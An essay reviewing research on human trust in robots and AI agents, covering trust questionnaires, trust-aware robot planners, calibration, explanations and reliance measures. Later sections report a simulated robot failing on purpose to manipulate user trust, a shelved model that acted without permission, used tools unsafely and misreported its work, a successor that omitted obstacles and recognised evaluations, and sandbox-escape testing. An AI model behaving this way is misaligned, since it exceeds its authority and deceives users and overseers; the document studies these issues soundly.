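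Salem and colleagues found a similar gap in a less urgent setting. In their 2015 paper *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, participants visited a home where a robot behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made no clear difference to whether they did as it asked.

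The robot's request mattered more, and people's willingness depended partly on whether they could undo the result. This fits the OpenClaw students' reaction to an email they couldn't take back. Visitors may also have obeyed out of politeness, or because they thought the researchers were responsible for the letters and the plant. A robot's trouble navigating is also only weak evidence about whether its owner wants the letters thrown out.

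### What the questionnaires measure

Patton cites a count of more than 30 measures of trust in automation. The most common is a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of its items express trust and five express distrust. The researchers found that people who scored high on one set tended to score low on the other, so they treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale.

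In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested a trust questionnaire with 1,485 people, who watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Treating trust and distrust as a single scale fitted the answers poorly. The fit was acceptable only when the researchers treated them as two separate factors, as an earlier study of the questionnaire in automation had also found.

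Many researchers reverse the 5 distrust answers and average them with the 7 trust answers, which can give people with different attitudes almost the same score. On a scale from 1 to 7, a 5 for distrust becomes a 3. Someone who answers 5 to everything, because she is both impressed and worried, scores (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12 = 4.2. Someone who answers 3 to everything, because she feels little trust or distrust, scores 3.8. The first person might use the system and check all of its work, while the second might not use it.

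The two factors don't prove that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, because people sometimes answer negative statements differently from positive ones, whatever the subject, and this alone can produce a second factor. Measuring distrust separately would be more clearly useful if it helped to predict behaviour, but this study couldn't test this because participants only watched other interactions and had nothing to delegate.

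Trust questionnaires may also measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues and another by Chancey and colleagues measure distinct constructs. Averaging correlations across studies, as Patton did, may therefore combine measures of different constructs.

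Other questionnaires are designed to measure several aspects of trust. One in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* has nine items that cover how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. The full Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust covers reliability and competence, as well as moral qualities such as sincerity. On Kristin Schaefer's scale, part of which Xie and colleagues used, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully. These estimates are closer to inferred capability than to a general attitude.

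Asking about several aspects of trust should help if different aspects matter for different choices, but there is little evidence on whether it does. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust and found that trust in an AI's competence had a small effect on whether people relied on it (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). This effect is hardly stronger than Patton's average for trust as a whole. In the drone experiment, predictions improved when they used separate beliefs as well as trust, mainly because of the belief about intention alignment, but each belief was measured with a single slider rather than a validated questionnaire.

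A better test would give people both a single trust question and a multi-dimensional questionnaire, then see which better predicts what a new group of people delegates. It should also match the questions to the choice being predicted. Asking whether a car can park in a tight space may well predict whether people let it park there better than a long questionnaire about the whole car.

### Trust and expertise in AI-assisted work

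In most of these experiments, people made many small choices with clear options. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) instead watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend half an hour with an AI agent on one open-ended task, building a model to predict which employees will leave. The data didn't include who had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute for that information.

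Left to itself, the agent tended to invent this missing information from the same variables that it then used to make predictions. The model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but that figure was meaningless because the method was circular. Eleven of the 15 participants who produced a model submitted one with this flaw without noticing it.

Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results (correlation 0.68) and more satisfied with the agent (correlation 0.53), but their work was neither more complete nor more valid.

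Ma and colleagues also compared how involved people said they would be with how involved they were. Participants placed themselves on a five-level scale, from leaving everything to the agent to doing everything themselves, and two researchers later rated each session on the same scale. The 12 people with less expertise in data science overestimated their involvement by about one level on average, while the eight experts were close to accurate.

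What people had said about delegation was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who stayed more involved tended to finish less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understand their work better (0.73).

Comparing what participants said with what they did is slightly unfair, because they described their usual work and then faced an unfamiliar task. One trusting expert said he would normally look only at summaries, but would start more manually with data he didn't know. Novices may have had the opposite problem, relying on AI even when they didn't trust it. A designer with the lowest trust score in the study said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to."

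Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Trust and expertise were also correlated in this group (0.51), and only one expert had low trust, so the study can't separate their effects very well.

### Using AI without trusting it

Surveys of whole populations also find people who use AI without much trust in it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

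The survey asked about AI in general, so a respondent could have been thinking of a chatbot when she reported her use and of automated hiring or medical diagnosis when she reported her trust. She may also use AI mainly for work she can check. A person who asks a chatbot for ten titles and picks one needs much less trust than a passenger who falls asleep in a self-driving car, but a survey can count both as regular users.

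## Robots that model what their users believe about them

Some researchers have built robots that estimate how much their users trust them, or what their users think the robots can do, from evidence such as when a passenger takes the wheel of a self-driving car. The car can't give her a questionnaire before every merge, and her answers would be a poor guide to whether she will take over. A robot with such an estimate can predict takeovers and avoid actions that are likely to provoke one. It can also correct a mistaken belief, for example by showing a nervous user that it handles easy jobs well before it tries a hard one.

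### Planning around a hidden opinion

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot as it collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot could either try by itself or ask the person to steer its arm. The team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, gained 1 if it asked for help, and got nothing if the person interrupted an attempt.

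Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time. If the person lets it try, the attempt is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 points, which is better than the 1 point for asking. But if she interrupts half of its attempts, trying is worth only 0.8 points, so the robot should ask. The robot has to predict whether she will interrupt before it can choose well.

The user's decision depends partly on her trust in the robot, which the robot can't observe. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Mangalindan and colleagues treat the user's trust as the hidden state, which is either high or low. An observation is something the robot can detect that depends on the hidden state, such as an interruption. The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to each hidden state, and its policy is a rule that picks an action for every belief.

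Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that her trust is high. She interrupts 10% of the time if it is high and 60% if it is low. If she lets the robot try, Bayes' rule raises its belief to 69%. It then expects an interruption 25% of the time, so another attempt is worth about 1.2 points and it should go ahead. If she interrupts, its belief falls to 14%. It then expects an interruption 53% of the time, so another attempt is worth about 0.75 points and it should ask for help.

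This example looks only one move ahead and treats her trust as fixed. A full POMDP also models how each action might change the hidden state, so the robot may give up a point now to gain more later. In the experiments by Mangalindan and colleagues, asking for help with hard objects seemed to raise people's trust, and a robot that tracked trust scored better than one that ignored it.

Most people also interrupted more when their trust was low, but this finding is partly circular because the model estimated trust from the interruptions. The model's estimates followed the same pattern as people's own ratings, which is better evidence that the hidden state resembles trust.

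### OPTIMo and the supervised drone

OPTIMo, a model that Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, tracks a user's trust in a robot on a scale from 0 to 1. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) tested it with 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone. The drone tried to follow highways, forest paths and coastlines, and the researchers could steer it themselves whenever it strayed. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the screen prompted them to report, by pressing a button, whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They also rated their trust after each flight, which lasted about a minute.

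In its most detailed version, OPTIMo updates its estimate every three seconds. It first adjusts for the drone's performance:

expected trust = previous trust + a + b × performance + c × change in performance

Performance is 1 when the drone is working and 0 when it is failing. Xu fitted the other numbers separately for each user. For one user, a was −0.0089, b was 0.0153 and c was 0.0029, so three seconds of good flying raised trust by 0.0064 and the first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118. OPTIMo then updates its estimate of trust based on what the user did. A takeover raises the estimated probability that trust is low or falling, and a button press or a rating narrows the estimate further.

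The same model predicts takeovers. For this user, when there was no outside reason to take over, the formula was:

log-odds of a takeover = 131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9887 × change in trust

If trust is steady, the chance of a takeover falls from 99.6% at a trust of 0.80 to about 9% at 0.85. But the change in trust matters much more than its level. If trust has just dropped by 0.0118, the formula makes a takeover practically certain even for someone who trusted the drone completely. If it has just risen by 0.0064, a takeover is very unlikely even at a trust of 0.5. At least for this user, OPTIMo seems to largely detect recent mistakes.

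Xu trained OPTIMo on each user's first five flights and tested it on the other five. Its predictions of the trust ratings had an average error of 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per flight. An older equation by Lee and Moray, fitted to all users together, had an error of 0.14, although it also used a measure of performance that a working robot wouldn't normally have. The equation did much worse when fitted to each user separately, probably because five ratings are too few to learn from. OPTIMo had more data, including the buttons that users pressed to report changes in their trust.

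Predicting takeovers matters more for a robot's planning. In 72% of the three-second periods, OPTIMo correctly predicted whether the user in the example would take over. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the user took over. If the user left the drone alone in 72% of the periods, a model that never predicted a takeover would do just as well.

Xu also had every user repeat the same flights. Their trust ratings changed noticeably the second time, but the rate of takeovers did not change significantly. Xu concludes that a model needs to track trust over time. The result also suggests that trust can change without much effect on behaviour.

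The study couldn't show what a single trust value leaves out about intention, because in the tutorial Xu explained how trust in performance differs from trust in intentions, then told users to disregard trust in intentions. A user who thought the drone was following the wrong coastline on purpose was supposed to ignore that suspicion.

### Clearing a table in the right order

Xu's drone reacted to a loss of trust by slowing down and steering more smoothly, which was meant to invite the user's help. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) could plan several moves ahead. It cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object herself.

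| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To learn how people behave, the researchers showed 222 people videos of the robot and asked for their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest when it had been high. The resulting model turns trust into a belief about whether the robot will succeed with each object. From that belief it calculates the points to expect if the person doesn't step in, which determine how likely she is to let the robot continue:

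probability of letting the robot continue = 1 / (1 + e^(−expected points))

If a person thinks the robot has a 70% chance of moving the glass safely, the expected result is −0.6 points and she lets it continue 35% of the time. At 90%, the expected result is 1.8 points and she lets it continue 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same change in belief raises the probability that she lets the robot continue only from 67% to 71%. So a robot that never drops anything should start with the bottles, which people have little reason to protect, and move the glass after they have seen it succeed.

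The formula is crude. It predicts that even someone certain the robot will succeed with a bottle will stop it 27% of the time, because she gains only one point by letting it continue.

The researchers compared this robot with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. In an online experiment with 201 people, the robot that planned around trust earned significantly more points (p = 0.006). People stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can.

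Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The planner seems to have done better by reaching for the glass at the right time. But a robot that always took the safest objects first might have done just as well without estimating anyone's trust. Neither experiment included such a robot, and the planner's robot never failed, so it never had to adapt to failure.

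The evidence that trust improves predictions of people's choices is also weak. The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for one in which people's beliefs never changed. That difference improves AIC, the score Xie and colleagues used to compare their models, by about 6 points. But AIC also penalizes each coefficient by 2 points, and the model with trust has at least three more. Unless the researchers measured the fit on new people, the two models are about equally good.

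Chen and colleagues assume that the person and the robot want the same result, and that the person's trust depends mainly on how capable she thinks the robot is, so "trust" in their planner is mostly inferred capability. A later planner, in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), also keeps one hidden trust value and uses it to predict takeovers.

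### When a robot should lower trust

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. The team loses an average of 7.8 points if the person lets the robot try, so the person should step in. They also cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose.

The best policy for the team's score was for the robot to reach for the can first, to test the simulated person's trust. If she stepped in, the robot concluded that her trust was already low and went for the glass, expecting her to step in again. If she let it continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose to lower her trust before reaching for the glass.

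A policy that maximised trust instead had the robot reach for the glass first. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person was most likely to step in then, which would keep her from seeing the robot fail. If she did see it fail, that would reduce her trust less than a later failure would. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged a score of −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximised the team's score. The difference is small but statistically reliable. If real people behave like the model, it shows that more trust isn't always better for the team.

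Lowering the reward for the bottles made deliberate failure more attractive. Dropping all three lost at most 0.9 points, which was worthwhile if it made the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. With the original rewards, dropping them could lose 3 points and would need to raise that probability by as much as 38 percentage points.

Deliberate failure is dishonest, and it is also an imprecise way to correct a belief. The robot is good with bottles and bad with the glass, but its model of the user has only one trust value, so it can lower her trust in how it handles the glass only by lowering her trust in how it handles everything. If the job continued, she might start stepping in for objects that the robot could handle.

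### Separate beliefs about each ability

The planner in *Getting to Know One Another*, the shopping experiment from the laboratory behind the drone study, avoids this problem by keeping a separate estimate for each action. Lee and colleagues split every action into two parts:

probability of a result = probability that the result follows from success or failure × probability of that success or failure

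They call the first part world physics. For example, if the robot grips a cup successfully, the cup ends up in the bag. The second part is the agent's capability. The robot knows the physics and its own abilities, but it has to learn the person's abilities and estimate what she believes about the robot's. It uses the count of successes and failures described earlier for both.

The robot earns extra reward when her belief about its ability is close to the truth. To calculate this, it takes the smaller of the believed and true probabilities for success, does the same for failure, and adds the two. Suppose the robot picks a good yellow cup 80% of the time and the user starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure:

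overlap at the start = min(0.5, 0.8) + min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

After one success, her belief should be 0.67 and the overlap rises to 0.87. After three successes in a row, her belief should be 0.8 and the overlap reaches its maximum of 1. A fourth success would raise her belief to 0.83, making her slightly overconfident and lowering the overlap to 0.97. A robot that maximised trust would value the fourth success as much as the first.

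A robot that estimates a user's belief by counting its own successes may overestimate how quickly people learn. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports that people changed their beliefs by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. After one success, a user who learned this slowly would put the robot's chance of succeeding at 0.59 rather than 0.67. A robot that relied on the count might therefore stop demonstrating its skill too soon.

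The robot can also show its limits without failing at something else. In the experiment, it could hover above a bag of sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up. Participants could likewise signal that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up.

The intention in this model is the human's, since only the participant knew the shopping list. Participants couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaning agent, and a robot that didn't know this might conclude from their choices that the cleaning agent wasn't on the list. The robot faced the same problem as the children who watched a puppet leave the crackers on a high box.

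Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 24. Each participant played five rounds, in which the person and the robot took six turns each. Half worked with the new planner, and half with a standard one that inferred the shopping list but had no model of anyone's abilities. Those with the new planner earned more over the last three rounds (p = 0.002), although the fourth was the only individual round with a significant difference.

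They also rated their trust in the robot higher after the last round (p = 0.04). The planners didn't differ significantly on the other three questions, which asked whether the robot trusted the participant, understood her abilities and could infer her intentions. With four questions, a result of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. A standard correction for multiple tests, which the researchers applied to the rewards, would require a p-value below 0.0125.

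The exclusions are also a concern. Lee and colleagues removed four people for saying that the robot was worse than they were at picking up an item that they couldn't pick up at all. These people may not have been paying attention, but this is also the kind of mistaken belief that the planner was supposed to correct.

The new planner differed from the standard one in both its model of the participant's abilities and its attempts to correct her beliefs, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The new planner might have earned more just because it learned that she couldn't pick up the cleaning agent.

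Another method uses estimates of ability to decide who should do each task. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) assigns each task to the person or robot with the highest expected reward, based on the chance of success, the value of the task and the cost of using that agent. The robot learns what each agent can do and can use this to assign new tasks. But the "trust" here is the robot's estimate of its teammates' abilities. A person who doubts the robot's ability may still take back a job that the robot correctly assigned to itself.

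### Adapting to what the user wants

A passenger may take the wheel during merges because she dislikes the gaps her car leaves, not because she thinks it can't steer. If the car tracks only one trust value, it will register low trust and might respond by demonstrating its skill, for example by parking well. Leaving bigger gaps would work better, but to choose that response, the car needs to estimate what she thinks of its priorities.

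Bhat and colleagues' system, which advised players whether to send in an armoured robot, learned how each player weighed health against time. Learning this is different from estimating what the player believed about the system's own weights. According to *TIP* (2023), a paper on trust in larger teams, Bhat and colleagues modelled a user's trust with a Beta distribution. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the same distribution and updates it from the robot's record of performance, much like the count rule. A single such distribution can show how high trust probably is and how certain the estimate is, but not whether a user doubts the system's ability or its priorities.

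A system that predicts the effects of trust might also exploit them. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) discusses earlier simulations with a "reverse-psychology" model, in which a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. The robot could then get her to search a building by telling her not to, and it would have no reason to win back her trust. Researchers had addressed this by giving the robot an extra reward for gaining trust. The 2023 paper instead assumes that people ignore advice they distrust. It finds that, if they do, the robot needs no extra reward as long as its values match the user's.

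Zahedi and colleagues define trust to cover beliefs about both a machine's abilities and its goals. They tested whether changing one of these beliefs changes the matching kind of trust. They told 123 people about two types of robot that they were equally likely to meet, then showed them a video that revealed which type it was. In one scenario, the robot either lifted a heavy block or failed to. In another, it helped either the participant's friend or the friend's rival in a stacking contest.

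Failing to lift the block lowered trust in the robot's performance most, by 1.83 standard deviations, but it also lowered trust in its purpose by at least 0.7. Helping the rival lowered trust in the robot's purpose less, by 0.27, which wasn't statistically significant in a group of 18. Either people don't separate beliefs about performance and purpose as neatly as the model does, or the questionnaire doesn't measure them separately.

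### Whether richer models predict delegation better

None of these experiments shows that a robot with separate estimates of its user's beliefs predicts delegation better than a robot with one trust value. Lee and colleagues compared their planner with one that had no model of trust, and Zahedi and colleagues' results are questionnaire scores. Soh and colleagues' models of trust transfer did predict better than a single trust value, but they predicted ratings rather than delegation.

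*Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compared five ways of assigning tasks, including a version of Xu and Dudek's earlier work and a baseline without trust. Accounting for trust improved the performance of larger teams, but no single model was best for every project. The comparison measured team performance rather than how well each model predicted people's decisions.

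Most of the tasks also offered little chance for a richer model to do better, because people clearing a table or collecting groceries shared a score with their robot and had no reason to worry about its priorities. The drone game by Xie and colleagues would be a better test. Researchers could fit both kinds of model to each person's early decisions and see which better predicts the later ones. A model with a single trust value would treat every takeover as a sign of low trust, even when the participant thought the drone was an excellent photographer but wanted it to go to the other location.

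## Matching people's reliance on AI systems to the evidence

If a user's beliefs about a machine's capability and intention affect her decisions separately, she needs an accurate belief about each, for every task she might delegate. Designers sometimes treat trust as one quantity, as robots that track a single trust value do, and call a user well calibrated if her trust matches the machine's reliability. In this case, such a match is weak evidence that she holds accurate beliefs about both capability and intention.

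### How two mistakes can cancel out

Suppose an AI agent gets difficult tax calculations right 60% of the time and stays within its instructions 90% of the time. One user believes the reverse, that it gets the calculations right 90% of the time and stays within its instructions 60% of the time. If her overall trust is the average of the two beliefs, she rates the agent at 75 out of 100, the same as someone with accurate beliefs would.

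A user might delegate any job she thinks has at least an 80% chance of going well. If she asks an AI agent to calculate her taxes, it can only read her receipts, so the result depends on its skill. Sorting her inbox is easy, but the agent could delete messages or send replies, so the result depends on whether it follows its instructions.

| Job | Chance of success she expects | Real chance | Her choice | Choice with accurate beliefs |
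|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation | 90% | 60% | Delegate | Do it herself |
| Sorting the inbox | 60% | 90% | Do it herself | Delegate |

She gets both decisions wrong, although her trust rating looks perfect. Persuading her to trust the agent less might stop her from delegating the tax calculation, but it wouldn't help with the inbox. She needs to see how often its calculations are correct and, separately, what it does when it can access things she told it to leave alone.

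### Reliability figures and stated confidence

The simplest way to correct a belief about capability is to publish how often a system succeeds at each task. The AI system in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* answered 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel questions and 90% of picture questions correctly, an average of 60%. A user who gets 65% right in all three should answer everything herself if she knows only the system's average, but if she knows all three figures, she should delegate the picture questions, which raises her overall score to 73%.

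A single figure for a whole task doesn't show how accuracy varies between questions, so some systems also display their confidence in each answer. Suppose the system displays 90% for half of its travel answers and 30% for the rest, and is right about that often. If the user delegates only the first half and answers the rest herself, she can get about 78% of the travel questions right. But if the system displays 90% for every answer and is right only 60% of the time, she will delegate all of them and do worse than she would alone.

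Earlier studies had found that accuracy figures change how much people trust a system, so Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) left them out of their experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Whether such figures help people choose better depends on where they come from. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, most of the professionals who produced a model submitted one whose apparent accuracy of over 90% was meaningless. It would be safer to rely on a figure from someone who has tested the system on cases with known answers.

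### Robots that show their limits

To guess what else a robot can't do, a user needs to know why it fails, and a success rate doesn't show this. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements to show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. A robot that grips a heavy cup and stops might look as if it has crashed. Their simulated robot instead keeps its hand on the cup and repeatedly raises its elbow, so it looks as if it is trying to lift the cup.

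To find such a movement, a program works out where the hand would have gone if the task had been possible. It then moves other parts of the robot in that direction, using this score for each part:

match = length of the part's movement × length of the hand's intended movement × (cos θ)³

Here θ is the angle between the two movements. Larger movements score more because they are easier to notice, but a movement 45° off course scores only 35% as much as an equally long one in the right direction.

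The researchers showed 120 people videos of a robot attempting one of five impossible tasks, such as lifting the cup or pushing a shelf that wouldn't move. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot back away and repeat its failed attempt. The robot's goal was identified by 95% of people who saw the new movements and 60% of those who saw the repeated attempt. When people ranked possible causes of the failure, the correct cause came about second with the new movements and about third with the repeated attempt.

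The same failure could be described as "the cup was too heavy" or "the robot was not strong enough", and Kwon and colleagues didn't design the movements to distinguish the two. The difference matters for the next job, because the robot may manage another cup if this one was unusually heavy, but will have trouble with many objects if its arm is weak. The study shows that people understood the failure better, but not that they could predict what the robot would do next.

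Participants saw both robots and compared them. They rated the one with the new movements as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, although both had failed at the same task. Some of this extra trust may be reasonable, because a robot is easier to help if people can tell what has gone wrong. Participants did not have to decide whether to give either robot another job, so the effect on such choices is unknown.

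Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Show Me What You Can Do*, measured both beliefs and choices. They showed 202 people simulated robot arms that could reach only part of a work area. Each person watched four demonstrations of each arm. In one version, a program estimated where the viewer thought the arm could reach, then chose movements through places it could reach but the viewer probably doubted it could. A second version used efficient movements without tracking the viewer's beliefs, and a third moved the hand from place to place around the reachable area.

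People then marked the points they thought the arm could reach, and the researchers scored their answers:

overlap = reachable points marked / (all points marked + reachable points missed)

If an arm can reach 12 points and someone marks 12, 9 of them correctly, the overlap is 9 / (12 + 3) = 0.6. The demonstrations that took account of people's beliefs produced an average overlap 65% higher than the efficient movements did and 32% higher than the tour of the reachable area did.

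Next, each person took turns with the robot to clear four objects from a table. The robot could reach only two, so the quickest way was for the person to take the other two. People who had seen the belief-based demonstrations scored better than those who had seen the efficient movements, but not significantly better than those who had seen the tour. The task may have been too crude to show a difference, because it required knowledge of only four positions and someone choosing at random would do it perfectly a quarter of the time.

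The belief-based demonstrations improved people's beliefs but had no significant effect on their trust ratings. People's impressions of their own understanding were also unreliable. How far they said they could rely on the robot was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.019) with how well they relied on it when clearing the table.

The arm succeeded in all of these demonstrations, so people had to infer its limits from where it didn't go. The shopping robot built by Lee and colleagues could show a limit more directly, by hovering over an item it couldn't pick up.

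### When explanations reduce over-reliance

In many experiments, explanations that should have let people check an AI's reasoning did not help them reject its wrong answers. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, studies in which people and AI were about equally accurate found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. They suggest this happened because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a passage to check an explanation of it saves little effort compared with answering the question directly.

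A made-up example shows how effort could change this. A correct answer to a maze is worth 10 cents to a user, and an AI's suggestions are right 80% of the time. Solving the maze herself takes effort that she values at 1 cent if the maze is easy and 4 cents if it is hard. Following the AI's highlighted path takes effort that she values at 1 cent, and if the path is wrong, she still has to solve the maze.

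| | Accept without checking | Solve it herself | Check the highlighted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 8 cents | 9 cents | 8.8 cents |
| Hard maze | 8 cents | 6 cents | 8.2 cents |

A person should solve the easy maze herself and ignore the explanation. In the hard maze, she should accept the suggestion if it comes without an explanation and check it if it comes with one. The explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only in the hard maze.

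Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 people to find the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanations highlighted a path to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Explanations made no clear difference in either, although the researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had explanations. Later experiments by the same team found less over-reliance when explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more.

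These explanations were unusually easy to check, because anyone who follows the path can see it cross a wall, but the reasoning behind a legal or medical answer may contain a mistake that only an expert would notice. The experiment therefore supports using explanations that make errors quick to find, not explanations in general. People in the hardest condition also saw only about three wrong suggestions each, so the results are better evidence about the group than about any one person's habits.

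### Why ordinary success says little about intention

Demonstrations and explanations of this kind mostly concern whether a machine will get something right. A user also needs to know what it will do when following her instructions would keep it from finishing a task. Most tasks don't involve this conflict, so the machine's behavior on them reveals little about its priorities.

Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that her agent always respects her limits or that it breaks them half the time when they get in the way. If she watches it complete 100 tasks in which no limit gets in the way, she should still put the chance that it respects limits at 50%. If she then watches five tasks in which breaking a limit would help, and it respects the limit every time, she should be 97% sure:

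1 / (1 + 0.5⁵) = 0.97

She therefore learns more about the agent's intentions from five informative tasks than from 100 ordinary ones. Developers can create such tasks on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and heeds warnings. Another test checks whether the model leaves a honeypot, a deliberately planted temptation, alone while it works on difficult problems. The problems need to be difficult because a model that can easily solve a problem honestly has little to gain from cheating.

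### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help, but that it would go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had done.

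The system had therefore become more capable than its predecessor but less likely to stay within limits. A user who judged it by finished tasks would have had good reason to trust it more, even though letting it use her email unsupervised had become riskier.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that developers have to balance staying within scope against "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. An agent that stops to ask about every step stays within its limits but saves its user very little work, so the problem is harder than training a model to be more cautious.

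OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that it showed more signs of recognising when someone was evaluating it.

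Tests of intention are less informative when the agent can recognise them. In the earlier example, suppose an agent that ignores inconvenient limits recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. It would then break a limit in only 10% of tests. After five clean results, the user should be only 63% sure that the agent respects limits, compared with 97% if it could not recognise tests. Tests that look like ordinary work would help, as would records of what the agent does outside tests.

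### Previews, permissions and logs

Users can also protect themselves without knowing much about an agent's intentions, by limiting what it can do. The user with the inbox could let the agent label messages but not delete or send any. This wouldn't correct her mistaken belief that the agent ignores instructions 40% of the time, but she could still delegate the sorting because the agent couldn't do much harm.

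OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach to training. OpenAI can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also tests the barriers by having some of its strongest models try to get out.

Enforcing a limit makes it harder to learn how an agent would behave without it. If an agent has sent no email because it can't, the user learns nothing about what it would do with permission. She learns more if the software records each attempt that the limit blocks.

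A preview shows a planned action before it happens, so the user can stop an email she didn't mean to authorise. A preview works only if she notices the problem. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which people wrongly trusted agents whose plans looked plausible but contained subtle errors. They also cite Virk and Liu, who found that people without programming experience often missed critical flaws in AI-written analyses, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes. Previews are probably best for a few important actions, since someone who has to approve 50 steps an hour may stop reading them.

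A log lets people see afterwards what the agent did. The software that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent's own report may be incomplete, which happened more often with GPT-6.2 Astra. Pochampally and colleagues recommend such features after studying students and OpenClaw, but they didn't test whether any of the features would improve people's decisions.

### Measuring appropriate reliance as two rates

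Researchers need a measure of good reliance to test whether any of these methods works. Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. The first rate is how often she accepts the advice when her initial answer was wrong and the AI is right. The second is how often she keeps her initial answer when it was right and the AI is wrong.

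Suppose a person answers 100 questions with advice from an AI. She and the AI are both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 30, and she accepts its advice on 21 of those, a rate of 70%. Only she is right on the other 10, and she keeps her answer on 4 of those, a rate of 40%. Her final score is 50 + 21 + 4 = 75.

| Strategy | Accepts right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Final score |
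|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 0% | 100% | 60 |
| Always take the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| What she actually did | 70% | 40% | 75 |
| Perfect judgement | 100% | 100% | 90 |

She would have scored higher by accepting all the advice, so a researcher who looked only at scores might recommend blind acceptance. The two rates show that she could gain up to 9 points by accepting more of the right advice and up to 6 by rejecting more of the wrong advice.

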